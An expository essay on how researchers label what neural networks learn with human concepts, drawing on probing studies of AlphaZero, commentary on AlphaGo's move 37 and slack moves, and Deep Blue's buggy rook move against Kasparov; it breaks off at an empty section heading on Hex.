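# Mislabeling Learned Strategies with Familiar Human Concepts

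## What it means to label a learned strategy

Mislabeling means describing what a trained neural network has learned with a familiar human concept that doesn't fit it. The problem arises because the network's strategies come from training rather than from a programmer, so researchers have to work out afterward what they are. Researchers usually describe them in words that people already use about each other. For example, they might say that a chess program "looks ahead", a Go program "understands" which groups of stones will live, or an Atari agent "aims at the tunnel" through a wall of bricks. Each of these descriptions is a label, a claim that some behavior, or some pattern or part inside the network, corresponds to a named human concept or strategy. Some labels hold up well, but others fail, and the failure can stay hidden until the network encounters a situation unlike those it trained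 on.

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input, such as a chess position written as numbers, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple rule to the result, and passes on one number, called its activation. A game-playing network outputs a preference among the possible moves, often with an estimate of who is winning. The resulting mapping from situations to actions is called the policy. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the output scores better.

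AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned by playing against itself, without training on any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied it partly because earlier reports of human-like concepts came from networks trained on human data, which could have been the source of those concepts. AlphaZero also shows why a label should specify which part of a system it describes. The full program combines a network with a search procedure that tries out continuations before each move, so "AlphaZero looks ahead" is plainly true of the program but much harder to establish for the network alone.

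Researchers describe learned strategies in human words partly because the alternative is a table of numbers too large for anyone to read. McGrath and colleagues add that if a strong network's inner workings bear no resemblance to human concepts, people will get only limited explanations of its decisions, and further study probably won't help. Chess also offers a ready stock of concepts, many of which programmers had already turned into formulas for older chess engines. This puts researchers in an awkward position, because the human vocabulary is both the most convenient tool and the one they hope will work.

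### A green exit on the right

Suppose an agent is trained to move around grids that each have one exit, a tall green door that fills the right-hand side. After training, the agent reaches the door every time, and an observer writes down "it seeks the exit". Two other observers of the same runs could write "it goes to green" or "it goes right", and nothing in those runs would prove either of them wrong. The three descriptions would predict different behavior only if someone changed the grid.

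| Grid | "Seeks the exit" predicts | "Goes to green" predicts | "Goes right" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green door on the right (training) | moves right | moves right | moves right |
| Green door on the left (position changed) | moves left | moves left | moves right, away from the door |
| Red door on the right (color changed) | moves right | no particular direction | moves right |
| Red door on the left (both changed) | moves left | no particular direction | moves right |

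Moving the door exposes an agent that only goes right, and repainting it exposes one that only goes to green, but these two tests are not quite enough. An agent with the rule "go to green if there is any, otherwise go right" follows the green door to the left and reaches the red door on the right, just as an exit-seeker would. Only the bottom row distinguishes it from an exit-seeker. An agent that heads for whatever stands out from the floor passes all four rows, and will keep passing until someone adds a bright patch that isn't a door.

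Descriptions like these are rival labels because they fit the same observations but predict different results in a new case. How many remain possible depends on what the experimenter has varied. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models. If a text's sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes will not separate them. The evidence then supports a set of descriptions, and a researcher who chooses one of them is going beyond the evidence.

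### Four claims behind one label

Suppose the agent passes every test anyone can think of. A researcher who says "it seeks the exit" may still be claiming any of four things:

- Fit: the agent behaves as the label predicts, in new cases as well as old ones.
- Information: in addition, something inside the network tracks where the exit is.
- Use: the network relies on that inner record when it selects moves.
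- Procedure: the network carries out the steps that the label names, for instance working out a route to the exit before setting off.

The tests in the table bear on fit. They involve no look inside the network at all.

Information is easier to find than one might expect, because a signal can contain it in a form that is hard to extract. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that the signals leaving the retina already contain the identity of the object in view, though extracting it takes a lot more processing. Researchers therefore tend to ask whether a probe, a simple model that is usually just a weighted sum of activations, can read the concept off. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network needs what the probe found. Baker and colleagues mention image networks that were trained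 only to name the kind of object shown, but whose middle layers also let an experimenter read the object's pose.

To show that a network uses information, a researcher has to intervene on it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If the activations at one layer predict its refusals, a researcher may say that refusal is readable at that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, since something earlier in the network may drive both the activations and the refusals. If overwriting the activations changes the rate of refusal, then editing at that point affects refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, and the result may not hold for new kinds of prompt. In the grid, the matching experiment would overwrite the agent's inner record of the door's position with "left" and observe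 which way the agent turns. The difference between containing information and using it does arise in practice. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) reports models that met several criteria for having a concept but failed the causal ones.

For procedure the standard is higher again. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It shows two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs are alike in their relation, both "same" or both "different". The obvious procedure checks the first pair, checks the second pair, then compares the two verdicts. To say that a network carries this out, one has to find something inside it that stands for each intermediate verdict, and then show that tampering with the network has the effects that tampering with the procedure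 would have. In symbols:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H the named procedure, i an intervention on the network and ω(i) the matching intervention on the procedure. The function τ translates the network's state into the procedure's terms. The equation holds when running the altered network and translating the result gives the same answer as running the altered procedure.

A trained network did meet this standard on the pairs task, but the verdicts showed up only after the experimenters rotated a layer's coordinates so that each verdict lay along a direction involving many units. This raises the question of how much re-description to allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It also computes whether the first pair matches, but doesn't use that result in the answer. Under a flexible enough translation,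 this circuit also counts as carrying out the three-step procedure. Geiger and colleagues don't settle which translations to allow and think it depends on the purpose of the explanation, so a claim about procedure rests partly on a decision by the person making it.

We can't reasonably expect every study to cover all of this. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) notes that few brain studies give evidence on every aspect of representation, and that making a strong case takes several studies together. Problems arise when a researcher has evidence that a system contains certain information but writes that it follows a certain procedure.

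### How a label goes wrong

Proxies are probably the most familiar failure. The label names one thing, but the network responds to another that happened to occur with it, as with green and the exit. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a researcher who looks for the concept "basketball" using pictures in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The researcher may find "orange" instead. He also cites an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

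A label can also be roughly right but too broad or too narrow. "Seeks the exit" is too broad for an agent that finds doors only on grids of the size it trained on, and "goes to green" is too narrow for one that goes to any bright color. Sometimes the data aren't enough to determine how broad the label should be. Neuroscientists classically describe certain cells in the visual cortex as edge detectors because they respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. As Baker and colleagues note, such a cell could equally stand for an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects in the world, or a small element of texture, since its responses correlate with all three.

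A label can also name the right part of the network but give it the wrong role. Suppose a probe finds the door's position in one group of units, and the researchers call that group the navigator. Those units may feed only the network's estimate of how many steps remain, while another part of the network chooses the direction. The network does represent the door's position, as the probe found, but editing those units would not steer the agent.

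Finally, an agent may have no single strategy to label. It could have memorized a separate response for each of a few hundred training grids. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes that talk of beliefs and wants is legitimate only where it ties together episodes that otherwise have little in common. He thinks this explains why it seems wrong to credit a thermostat with wants. An agent that only ever steps right also fails this condition, because its runs are all alike. The memorizing agent is a less clear case. "Seeks the exit" does tie its training runs together, but only because whoever built the grids put an exit in each one, and the label doesn't predict what the agent will do on a new grid.

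### Wishful mnemonics

The worry about names is much older than these networks. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about colleagues who gave their programs and data structures names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, in his words, "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is the person most likely to be misled. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Paine (2009), in a column also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, objects that such names describe what the programmer would like the program to do, when they should describe what it does.

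The programmers McDermott wrote about named things while building them. In a trained network, units already have neutral names, a layer and a number, and people add the wishful names later, when they try to interpret the units. That ought to make his advice easier to follow. Still, a name like G0034 can only be a starting point, because it predicts nothing and so can't be wrong, and a report full of such names would explain very little. McDermott's phrase "until proven innocent" allows a more descriptive name once someone has shown that it fits.

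Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revived the complaint for deep learning. She cites Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who spoke of "AlphaGo's goal" of beating the best human players, and David Silver, who led the research on that Go program and said that AlphaGo did not think it would win until towards the end of a match. She extends the point to benchmarks, since putting "reading comprehension" in a benchmark's name invites people to conclude that a high score shows reading comprehension. Mitchell argues that even if experts know they are using shorthand, it misleads the public and can also shape, without their noticing, how experts think about their own systems. Her claim about experts is empirical and close to what psychologists study as confirmation bias, but she asserts it more than she demonstrates it.

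### What would make a label correct

People who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about what a label has to match. One answer is that a label only has to predict behavior. Daniel Dennett (1971) developed this view in *Intentional Systems*, using a chess-playing computer as his main example. An opponent could try to predict the computer's moves from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but Dennett thought neither was practical with the best machines of the day. The remaining option was to ask which move would be most rational, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer has. Dennett called this the Intentional stance, and it amounts to treating the computer as if it had beliefs and desires. He considered doubts about whether it "really" has them misplaced. The predictions are the same whether one calls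 them beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots".

On this view, "seeks the exit" is correct for the grid agent if it predicts the agent's behavior better than the alternatives do. This has the merit that the label must yield predictions about cases nobody has seen yet. But the method assumes that the system is well designed for its goal, and Dennett warned that the predictions fail where the design is weak. Training gives some reason to make that assumption for grids like the training grids, but much less for others. The Intentional stance also doesn't distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike, which matters little to someone playing against the system but a lot to someone who wants to change it. Dennett allowed for this by assigning the Intentional stance to the opponent, the design stance to the redesigner and the physical stance to the repairman. A researcher who examines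 the inside of a network is no longer in the opponent's position, so successful prediction can't be the researcher's only goal.

The other main answer is that the label has to match a representation inside the system. Geiger and colleagues adopt three criteria from Harding. An inner state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. Correlation alone cannot satisfy the last criterion. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets, and Baker and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that a brain area responds identically to both. Judged by correlation alone, the area represents "face or outlet" and never makes a mistake. Its response to the outlet counts as an error about faces only relative to some task, such as spotting other people.

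But allowing for error means sometimes choosing a description that fits the network less well. Suppose a network follows the three-step procedure for the pairs task except on one input, where it gives the wrong answer. A more complicated description that includes the exception fits perfectly, so to call the answer a mistake, one has to prefer the simpler description, as Geiger and colleagues concede. They suggest that simpler descriptions may predict better in general, or that the larger system may treat the odd answer as an error to correct. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither gives a rule for how many exceptions a label can have before it is false. Not every account requires the possibility of misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it off its list of conditions, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for its own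 purposes.

Both answers assume that a human concept is a sensible thing to look for. Freiesleben questions this. In what he regards as the common story in machine learning, networks now do tasks that only people could do before, and people do these tasks using concepts, so networks must have developed the same concepts. These concepts are supposed to sit in identifiable parts of the network, on many accounts in single units.

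He grants that networks perform well, though he notes that theory can't yet guarantee this and that they sometimes succeed through shortcuts like the snow. He sets aside how people store and process concepts. His first objection is to the word "must". A network that separates sweaters from shoes could use overall shape, laces and pleats, a fabric texture that people never attend to, or some accident of the photographs, and any of these would work on the data. The evidence he reviews on which of these cues networks learn is mixed. Parts of a trained network often transfer well to new tasks, so what it learned can't all be accidental. Yet noise too faint for a person to see can make a classifier label a panda a gibbon, so the network must also rely on features that people don't.

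He is more critical of the idea that single units represent concepts. By his definition, part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or altering that part removes or changes the concept's effect on the prediction. He then examines a well-known method that matches units in image networks with regions that people have marked in the pictures. The best examples shown overlapped with the marked region by about 30 percent, and an overlap of 4 percent was enough to count as a match. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". Removing units reduced performance on the affected class by about 8 percent on average, and by 50 percent in one extreme case.

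Networks may still hold some human concepts. In an earlier paper, Freiesleben and colleagues argued that networks represent only conditional probabilities, meaning how likely each answer is given the input. In his later work, he thinks it likely that networks learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and speculates that the useful non-human ones are more numerous. So a human label may be right, but a network's success at a human task is not evidence for it.

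The best reply to Freiesleben has two parts, the first much stronger than the second. Against his argument about single units, the pairs task offers a network whose concepts lie along directions shared among many units, yet it responds to interventions as the labels predict. Freiesleben's definition allows for this, since a "part" of a model can be a combination of smaller parts. The weak results for individual units therefore count against attaching labels to single units, but not against the labels themselves. Against his argument from "must", the obvious evidence is AlphaZero, which never saw a human game. McGrath and colleagues found that they could reconstruct many human chess concepts from its activations, often more accurately than from the raw position, so some human concepts seem to arise without anyone supplying them. But Freiesleben also requires a concept to have a functional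 role, and a probe shows only that the information is present. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, "and not causation in any forms".

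## Expert commentary on chess and Go programs

Expert commentary is the oldest kind of evidence for a label, since strong players were describing how programs play long before anyone trained a probe on a network. It is also the easiest to collect, because it requires only the program's moves. For the same reason, it is evidence only of whether a label fits the program's play.

### What commentators saw in AlphaZero and its relatives

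In December 2017 DeepMind published games between AlphaZero and Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess engines. Commentators singled out a game that left Stockfish in zugzwang, a position in which every legal move leaves a player worse off than passing would. Anyone can check on the board that Stockfish was in zugzwang, but that doesn't establish that AlphaZero was aiming for it. A program that just picks the move with the best prospects will tend to take away the opponent's good moves, and sometimes none will be left.

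The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's games at much greater length in their book *Game Changer* (2019). They described how AlphaZero often advanced its rook's pawn, the pawn that starts on the edge of the board in front of a rook, far up the board to take squares away from the opposing king. A computer can confirm this habit by counting, but its purpose is harder to determine. The explanations "it attacks the king", "it gains space" and "it cramps the king for a later endgame" all predict the same push when the enemy king is on that side. Games in which the king went to the other side would be more informative, because a program that pushes the pawn to attack the king should do so less often in those games.

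In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Players learn standard corner sequences, called joseki, that give both sides a fair result. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, found several well-known joseki during training and later came to favor variations that were new to professionals. Saying that the program "has learned human joseki" was therefore fair at one stage of training but misleading later.

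The same paper described as surprising that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late. A ladder is a zigzag chase in which every attacking move threatens immediate capture, and a stone on the far side of the board can decide who wins it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) also mentions an observation that AlphaZero, despite its strength, seemed unable to work out fully where a ladder leads. Human beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, since they can look along the diagonal and see what is in the way. A commentator who sees a program open like a professional and concludes that it must know the basics is assuming that it learned in the same order people do.

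### Move 37 and the slack moves

AlphaGo, the earlier program that had first trained on human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game it played a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually make this move closer to the edge, because pressing from the fifth line lets the opponent take a lot of territory underneath. The commentators on the English-language broadcast at first wondered whether it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo some months earlier, said it was not a human move and called it beautiful. People soon came to describe the move as "creative" more than anything else.

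DeepMind supplied one measurement of how unusual move 37 was. A network in AlphaGo, trained to predict the moves of strong human players, gave it a probability of about one in ten thousand. This is good evidence that a person would hardly ever play the move. It also means that AlphaGo's search and what it had learned from self-play led it to the move, rather than imitation. But the probability doesn't show whether the move was a deep idea, as the word "creative" suggests, or one of several moves with about the same chance of winning.

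Commentators on the match also noticed slack moves, which gave away a point or two for no visible gain, mostly when AlphaGo was already ahead. In a human player these would be signs of carelessness. AlphaGo's training gives another explanation. DeepMind's 2016 paper on the program defines the reward as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. If a move leads to a win with probability *p*, its expected reward is

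*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

and the number of points doesn't appear. Suppose one move wins by fifteen points 90 percent of the time, and another wins by half a point 97 percent of the time. The expected rewards are 0.80 and 0.94, so AlphaGo should choose the second, which looks slack to anyone counting territory. An Younggil, a professional who commented on the match, suggested that such a move might be better viewed as a declaration of victory than as a mistake.

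His reading is much better than "error", but there is a competing explanation. "Declaration of victory" implies that AlphaGo gives up points for safety. When it is far ahead, almost every sensible move wins, and its choice may depend on tiny inaccuracies in its estimates. In that case, a slack move gains nothing, and AlphaGo plays it only because its training never penalized the lost point. If AlphaGo was playing safe, its slack moves should simplify the game, whereas if the margin did not affect its choices, some of them should be pointless or even add complications. Knowing the reward removes the main reason for calling a lost point an error, but choosing between these two descriptions would require examining the moves.

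### Deep Blue in 1997

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. Engineers had programmed Deep Blue rather than training a network, and it searched up to 200 million positions per second. The case is useful here because its programmers could later say what had actually happened.

Kasparov won the first game. On its 44th move, in a losing position, Deep Blue played a rook move that lost at once, when a check with the same rook would have prolonged the game. ianb104's *Behind Deep Blue*, a reader's review of the book of that name by Deep Blue's designer Feng-hsiung Hsu, reports that Kasparov's team spent the whole night on the move and concluded that the machine had rejected the natural move because it saw that it led to a very deep checkmate.

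The engineers give a simpler explanation. Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but a bug made it switch at the last second and play a random one. Hsu's book gives the same account and adds that the bug, which involved how the program handled its clock, had earlier made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training game.

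"It saw a deep mate" was a reasonable explanation. Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, reprints analysis from 1997 by the grandmaster John Nunn, in which White still comes out far ahead after the check, but the line Nunn marks as strongest takes fourteen moves. A machine that could search that far might well have rejected the check. The one move available fit both the deep-mate explanation and the bug explanation. To tell which was right, someone would have needed to run the program on the position again or look at its records, and Kasparov's team could do neither that night.

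Many years later, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt also saw depth in a move caused by a bug, though he had no match to lose. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a discussion among computer-chess enthusiasts, he at first called the story of a random move nonsense. According to another member, he had argued that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue saw, which would imply an extremely deep search. He accepted that a bug had caused the move after a third member quoted the relevant pages of Hsu's book.

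The bug now seems well established, since two members of the team attest to it, but accounts differ on when the team fixed it. Hsu's book puts the repair on the night after game 1, while Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) puts it after game 4. The main dispute is over whether the move affected Kasparov. Campbell's theory is that it led him to overestimate the machine and so to miss a draw in game 2, though Campbell admits he doesn't know if this is true. Hyatt dismisses the theory as "idle speculation", and Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov considered it ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his later play.

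Popular accounts sometimes confuse this episode with another from game 2, in which Deep Blue could have won pawns with its queen but instead played a quiet bishop move that shut down Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov wrote afterward that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger", and during the match he hinted that a human had helped it. Deep Blue's log, which Hyatt reproduces, supports a more ordinary explanation. The program ranked the queen move first until the eleventh level of its search, where that move's score fell from 55 to 32 and the bishop move replaced it with a score of 37. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, found that the top engines at the time also did not go after the pawns immediately.

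"Sense of danger" described the play, and an opponent could have used it to predict more of the same, but it was wrong about where the behavior came from. Kasparov raised a version of this complaint to Doggers in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*. He recalled IBM telling him that the pawn-winning line was "too dangerous". He replied that this was a human evaluation and asked to see the numbers. He says he never got them, and he still isn't satisfied with IBM's explanations.

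By his own account, he lost half a point in that game because of one label. He resigned, and analysts soon discovered that he could have forced a draw. He told Doggers that he would have tried the drawing move against a human, but he assumed that the machine could not have missed it. The label "it doesn't miss such things" had worked well until then, but it failed on a case he had never seen.

### AlphaZero's openings and five centuries of human play

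Researchers can trace how a trained network's strategy developed. McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's opening moves at different stages of training with human games going back to 1475. Their sample has only 135 games from before 1800, but about 10,000 per decade from the twentieth century onward.

The researchers measured the variety of first moves using entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of each move. Entropy is zero if everyone plays the same move and 4.32 bits if all twenty legal first moves are equally likely, which is roughly where an untrained AlphaZero starts. After a million training steps, it had fallen to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three separate runs. Human play instead became more varied over time. Before 1800, nearly everyone opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen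 to 1.87 bits.

The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. AlphaZero's training games included deliberate randomness, which gave every move some chance of being played. Nobody recorded the games in which people first experimented, and by 1475 players already had a tradition to follow. Still, the contrast makes it hard to say that AlphaZero "retraced the history of chess", even though it ended up with many of the same openings.

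AlphaZero also learned the standard openings abruptly, between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, shortly after it had picked up the rough value of the pieces. It went from ignoring the king's-pawn opening to fully adopting it within about one percent of its training. The four most familiar replies to that opening rose from 20 percent of its preferences, the level expected by chance, to 80 percent.

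The Ruy Lopez opening shows how easily a commentator could read too much into a single AlphaZero run. Black has two main replies, a traditional pawn move and the Berlin defense, which people long considered slightly inferior until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, took it up at the top level. McGrath and colleagues trained four versions of AlphaZero that differed only in their random seed. Two gave the Berlin about 90 percent of their preference, and the other two gave it less than 8 percent and chose the pawn move instead. Chess theorists rate the replies about equal, so either choice is reasonable, but which one a run settled on was largely luck. An observer who saw only a run that favored the Berlin might report that the machine had recognized the defense's merits centuries faster than people did.

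### Kramnik's reading and its test

Kramnik, who co-authored the study, also reviewed games between versions of the program from successive stages of training. The team gave him 100 randomly chosen games from each pairing. He wrote his assessment before seeing the other results, a precaution commentators rarely take.

Kramnik thought the version at 16,000 training steps valued pieces crudely and lost material in complicated exchanges, which the version at 32,000 steps exploited. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he saw the main change in king safety. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. By 128,000 steps, he found AlphaZero much better at judging which attacks would succeed, so it could accept sacrificed pieces, defend and win. The team's statistics, which related the network's evaluations to standard chess concepts, also showed material becoming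 important before king safety. Kramnik hadn't seen these statistics, so the agreement is some evidence for his reading.

A version that had only become better at calculating a few moves ahead would also defend better, because miscalculation does the most damage when the king is under attack. The improvement therefore fits descriptions other than "it came to understand king safety." Kramnik himself thought that the 64,000-step version was somewhat stronger at everything.

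He also remarked that tactical skill (playing short forcing sequences) seemed to develop before positional skill (gradually improving the placement of one's pieces). The team tried to test this more specific claim. Kramnik picked ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and successive versions of the program played 1,000 games from each set.

| Versions | Openings | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost | Estimated rating gap |
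|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

McGrath and colleagues call the difference marginal, and the support it gives Kramnik may be even weaker than that. If tactics came first and positional skill caught up, the later pair should gain more in positional openings, yet the tactical gap is larger in both pairs. Positional openings also produce more draws, which shrinks any rating gap. Among decisive games, the later version's advantage is larger in positional openings. It won 95 percent of these games in tactical openings and 98 percent in positional ones for the first pair, and 81 and 91 percent for the second. Kramnik may well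 be right that tactics came first, but this experiment doesn't show it.

### Telling rival labels apart

More games of the same kind wouldn't do much to show which label is right, because rival labels that predict the same moves gain equal support from every new game. Even positions built to test a label may not settle the question. Lovering and colleagues tested an AlphaZero-style agent on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. One concept they tested was the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them, arranged so that if the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other and still connect the pieces. They built boards on which the agent had to make that reply or lose. By the end of training, it could make the necessary replies for the bridge and the similar patterns they tried.

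They themselves point out that all of these tests also fit a much plainer description, "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain". They respond that the pass rates differed somewhat from pattern to pattern, and that an agent would still need the pattern to interrupt the chain. They seem to me to accept the second point too easily, because an agent that searched a move or two ahead would find the blocking cell without recognizing any pattern.

 

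Commentators could learn more from the games they already have by hiding who played them. In *Brave New Chess World*, written just after the 1997 match, Chabris predicted that chess masters who had never seen games 2 and 6 would take Deep Blue for the grandmaster and Kasparov for the computer. He didn't run the test, but it would have shown how much the labels "human" and "machine-like" depended on the moves and how much on knowing who made them. A similar test could check Kramnik's comments on king safety, by giving a second grandmaster unlabeled games and asking which version was which and why.

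Experts are still needed. The probes trained on AlphaZero could test only for concepts that already had a formula, and nobody had written one for "overestimates its own attacks", a tendency Kramnik noticed by looking through many games. Researchers could now measure it, for instance by comparing the network's estimate of its winning chances during an attack with how such attacks turned out, but they would first need someone to tell them it was worth measuring.

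## Reading chess and Hex concepts from a network's activations

Commentary is based only on a program's moves. Researchers can instead use a probe to test whether the network's activations contain a named concept, provided someone has written that concept as a formula.

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. The bishop-pair function returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. The mobility function compares how freely the two sides' pieces can move. Many of the functions came from Stockfish 8, which scores material, king safety, threats and other features separately and combines the scores into a total. The team wrote another 116 functions for features such as forks, pins, contested files and pawn structures.

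### Fitting and scoring a probe

AlphaZero's network passes a position through 20 main layers, each of which produces 16,384 activations, 256 for every square of the board. The researchers drew positions from 100,000 human games and removed duplicates. For each position they computed the concept's value, *c*, and recorded the activations at one layer, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on. They then fitted a probe that estimates the concept as a weighted sum:

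*ĉ* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

For a yes-or-no concept, a further function squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make this quantity as small as possible over as many as 100,000 positions:

average of (*ĉ* − *c*)² + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*b*|)

The first part is the probe's error, and the second is a penalty on large weights, with λ setting its strength. The penalty drives most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small fraction of the activations. Without it, a probe with over 16,000 adjustable weights could fit chance patterns in the sample. Keeping the probe simple also limits its ability to compute the concept itself. A powerful enough probe could calculate the concept from the locations of the pieces, and its success would show only that the network's activations still encode those locations.

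The team scored each probe on 30,000 positions that had played no part in the fitting:

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²

Here *c̄* is the concept's average value. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. At a score of 0.75, a typical error is about half the concept's standard deviation. For yes-or-no concepts, the team used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

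As a baseline for these scores, the team fitted the same kind of probe to the raw input. If a weighted sum of the input can already recover a concept, recovering it from the activations is no evidence that the network computes anything. They also fitted probes to predict random numbers, to check that the method doesn't succeed on arbitrary targets. Finally, they repeated the procedure at many points in training with the same positions and fitting method, so any change in the score had to come from the network.

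A rising *r*² means that the network has put information about a position into a form that a weak probe can use. The network can't add information about the position, since its activations depend only on its input.

### What the probes could and couldn't read

Stockfish's total score is the engine's overall assessment of who stands better. Early in training, probes on the network's activations after ten layers barely predicted it. Their *r*² began to climb after 16,000 training steps, was above 0.75 from 64,000 steps onward, and leveled off at about 128,000. Many other concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results.

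Probes for material in chess show why the controls matter. A probe can read the number of pieces a player has from the raw input and from any layer at any point in training, so a high score for this concept is no sign of learning. A probe can read the difference in material between the two sides only after training, so a high score for that concept is much better evidence that the network learned it.

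In well-trained versions of AlphaZero, the scores for threats and for the difference in piece counts peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information in further calculations and then either discards it or stores it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Someone who probed only the last layer might have reported that AlphaZero doesn't track threats.

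The probes never read some concepts well, and most of these involve pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same color as a bishop. The sparsity penalty may partly explain this, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a concept about them may need many nonzero weights. McGrath and colleagues give a similar example with the queen. Suppose the network marks a capturable queen on whichever square it stands. A sparse probe may put weight only on the squares where queens are most often in danger, and so miss capturable queens elsewhere even though the network marks them.

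A low score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which is about detecting bias in language models, points out that control tasks only test whether a positive finding is trustworthy. To interpret a negative finding, a researcher also needs a power analysis, which estimates how strong a signal must be for the probe to detect it. Without one, it would be hasty to conclude from a low score that AlphaZero ignores the pawns on its bishop's color.

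### Twelve positions with a queen to take

McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05 percent of predictions, about 15 positions, from the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

The two programs search differently, which probably explains the pattern. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring function doesn't have to allow for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the coming capture into account. In these positions, the probe's "wrong" prediction was therefore probably a better guide to who was winning than the output of Stockfish's scoring function.

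Given a high *r*² on Stockfish's total, we could label what the network computes as something like Stockfish's score, or as its own estimate of who is ahead, which usually agrees with Stockfish's. The two differ when a queen is hanging, and there the evidence favors the network's own estimate. McGrath and colleagues say they tried this combination of concept, layer and training stage first, without tuning the cutoff. They also warn that the case is likely to be exceptional, and that many large errors may be failures of the probe.

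They also acknowledge that even a successful probe can't distinguish the human concept from a proxy that correlates with it. Testing on new positions doesn't help if the two also correlate there. No value of *r*² marks a concept as present, although they find sharp jumps during training more convincing than a high score alone.

The natural remedy is to change one concept and leave the rest alone, but this is hard to do in chess. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so "the queen can be captured" and "the king is in check" change together. Researchers could alter the activations directly, but this may put the network into states that never occur in play and make its later calculations meaningless.

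People also chose the concepts, which biases the results toward what they thought to include. As a partial check, the team used a method that breaks activations into recurring patterns without reference to any concept. It produced 36 patterns per layer, 720 in all. The team recognized some, such as a count of how many enemy pieces could move to each square, but couldn't explain most of those in the later layers. The high scores therefore apply to the part of the network that chess players already had words for.

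### Hex: nine concepts on artificial boards

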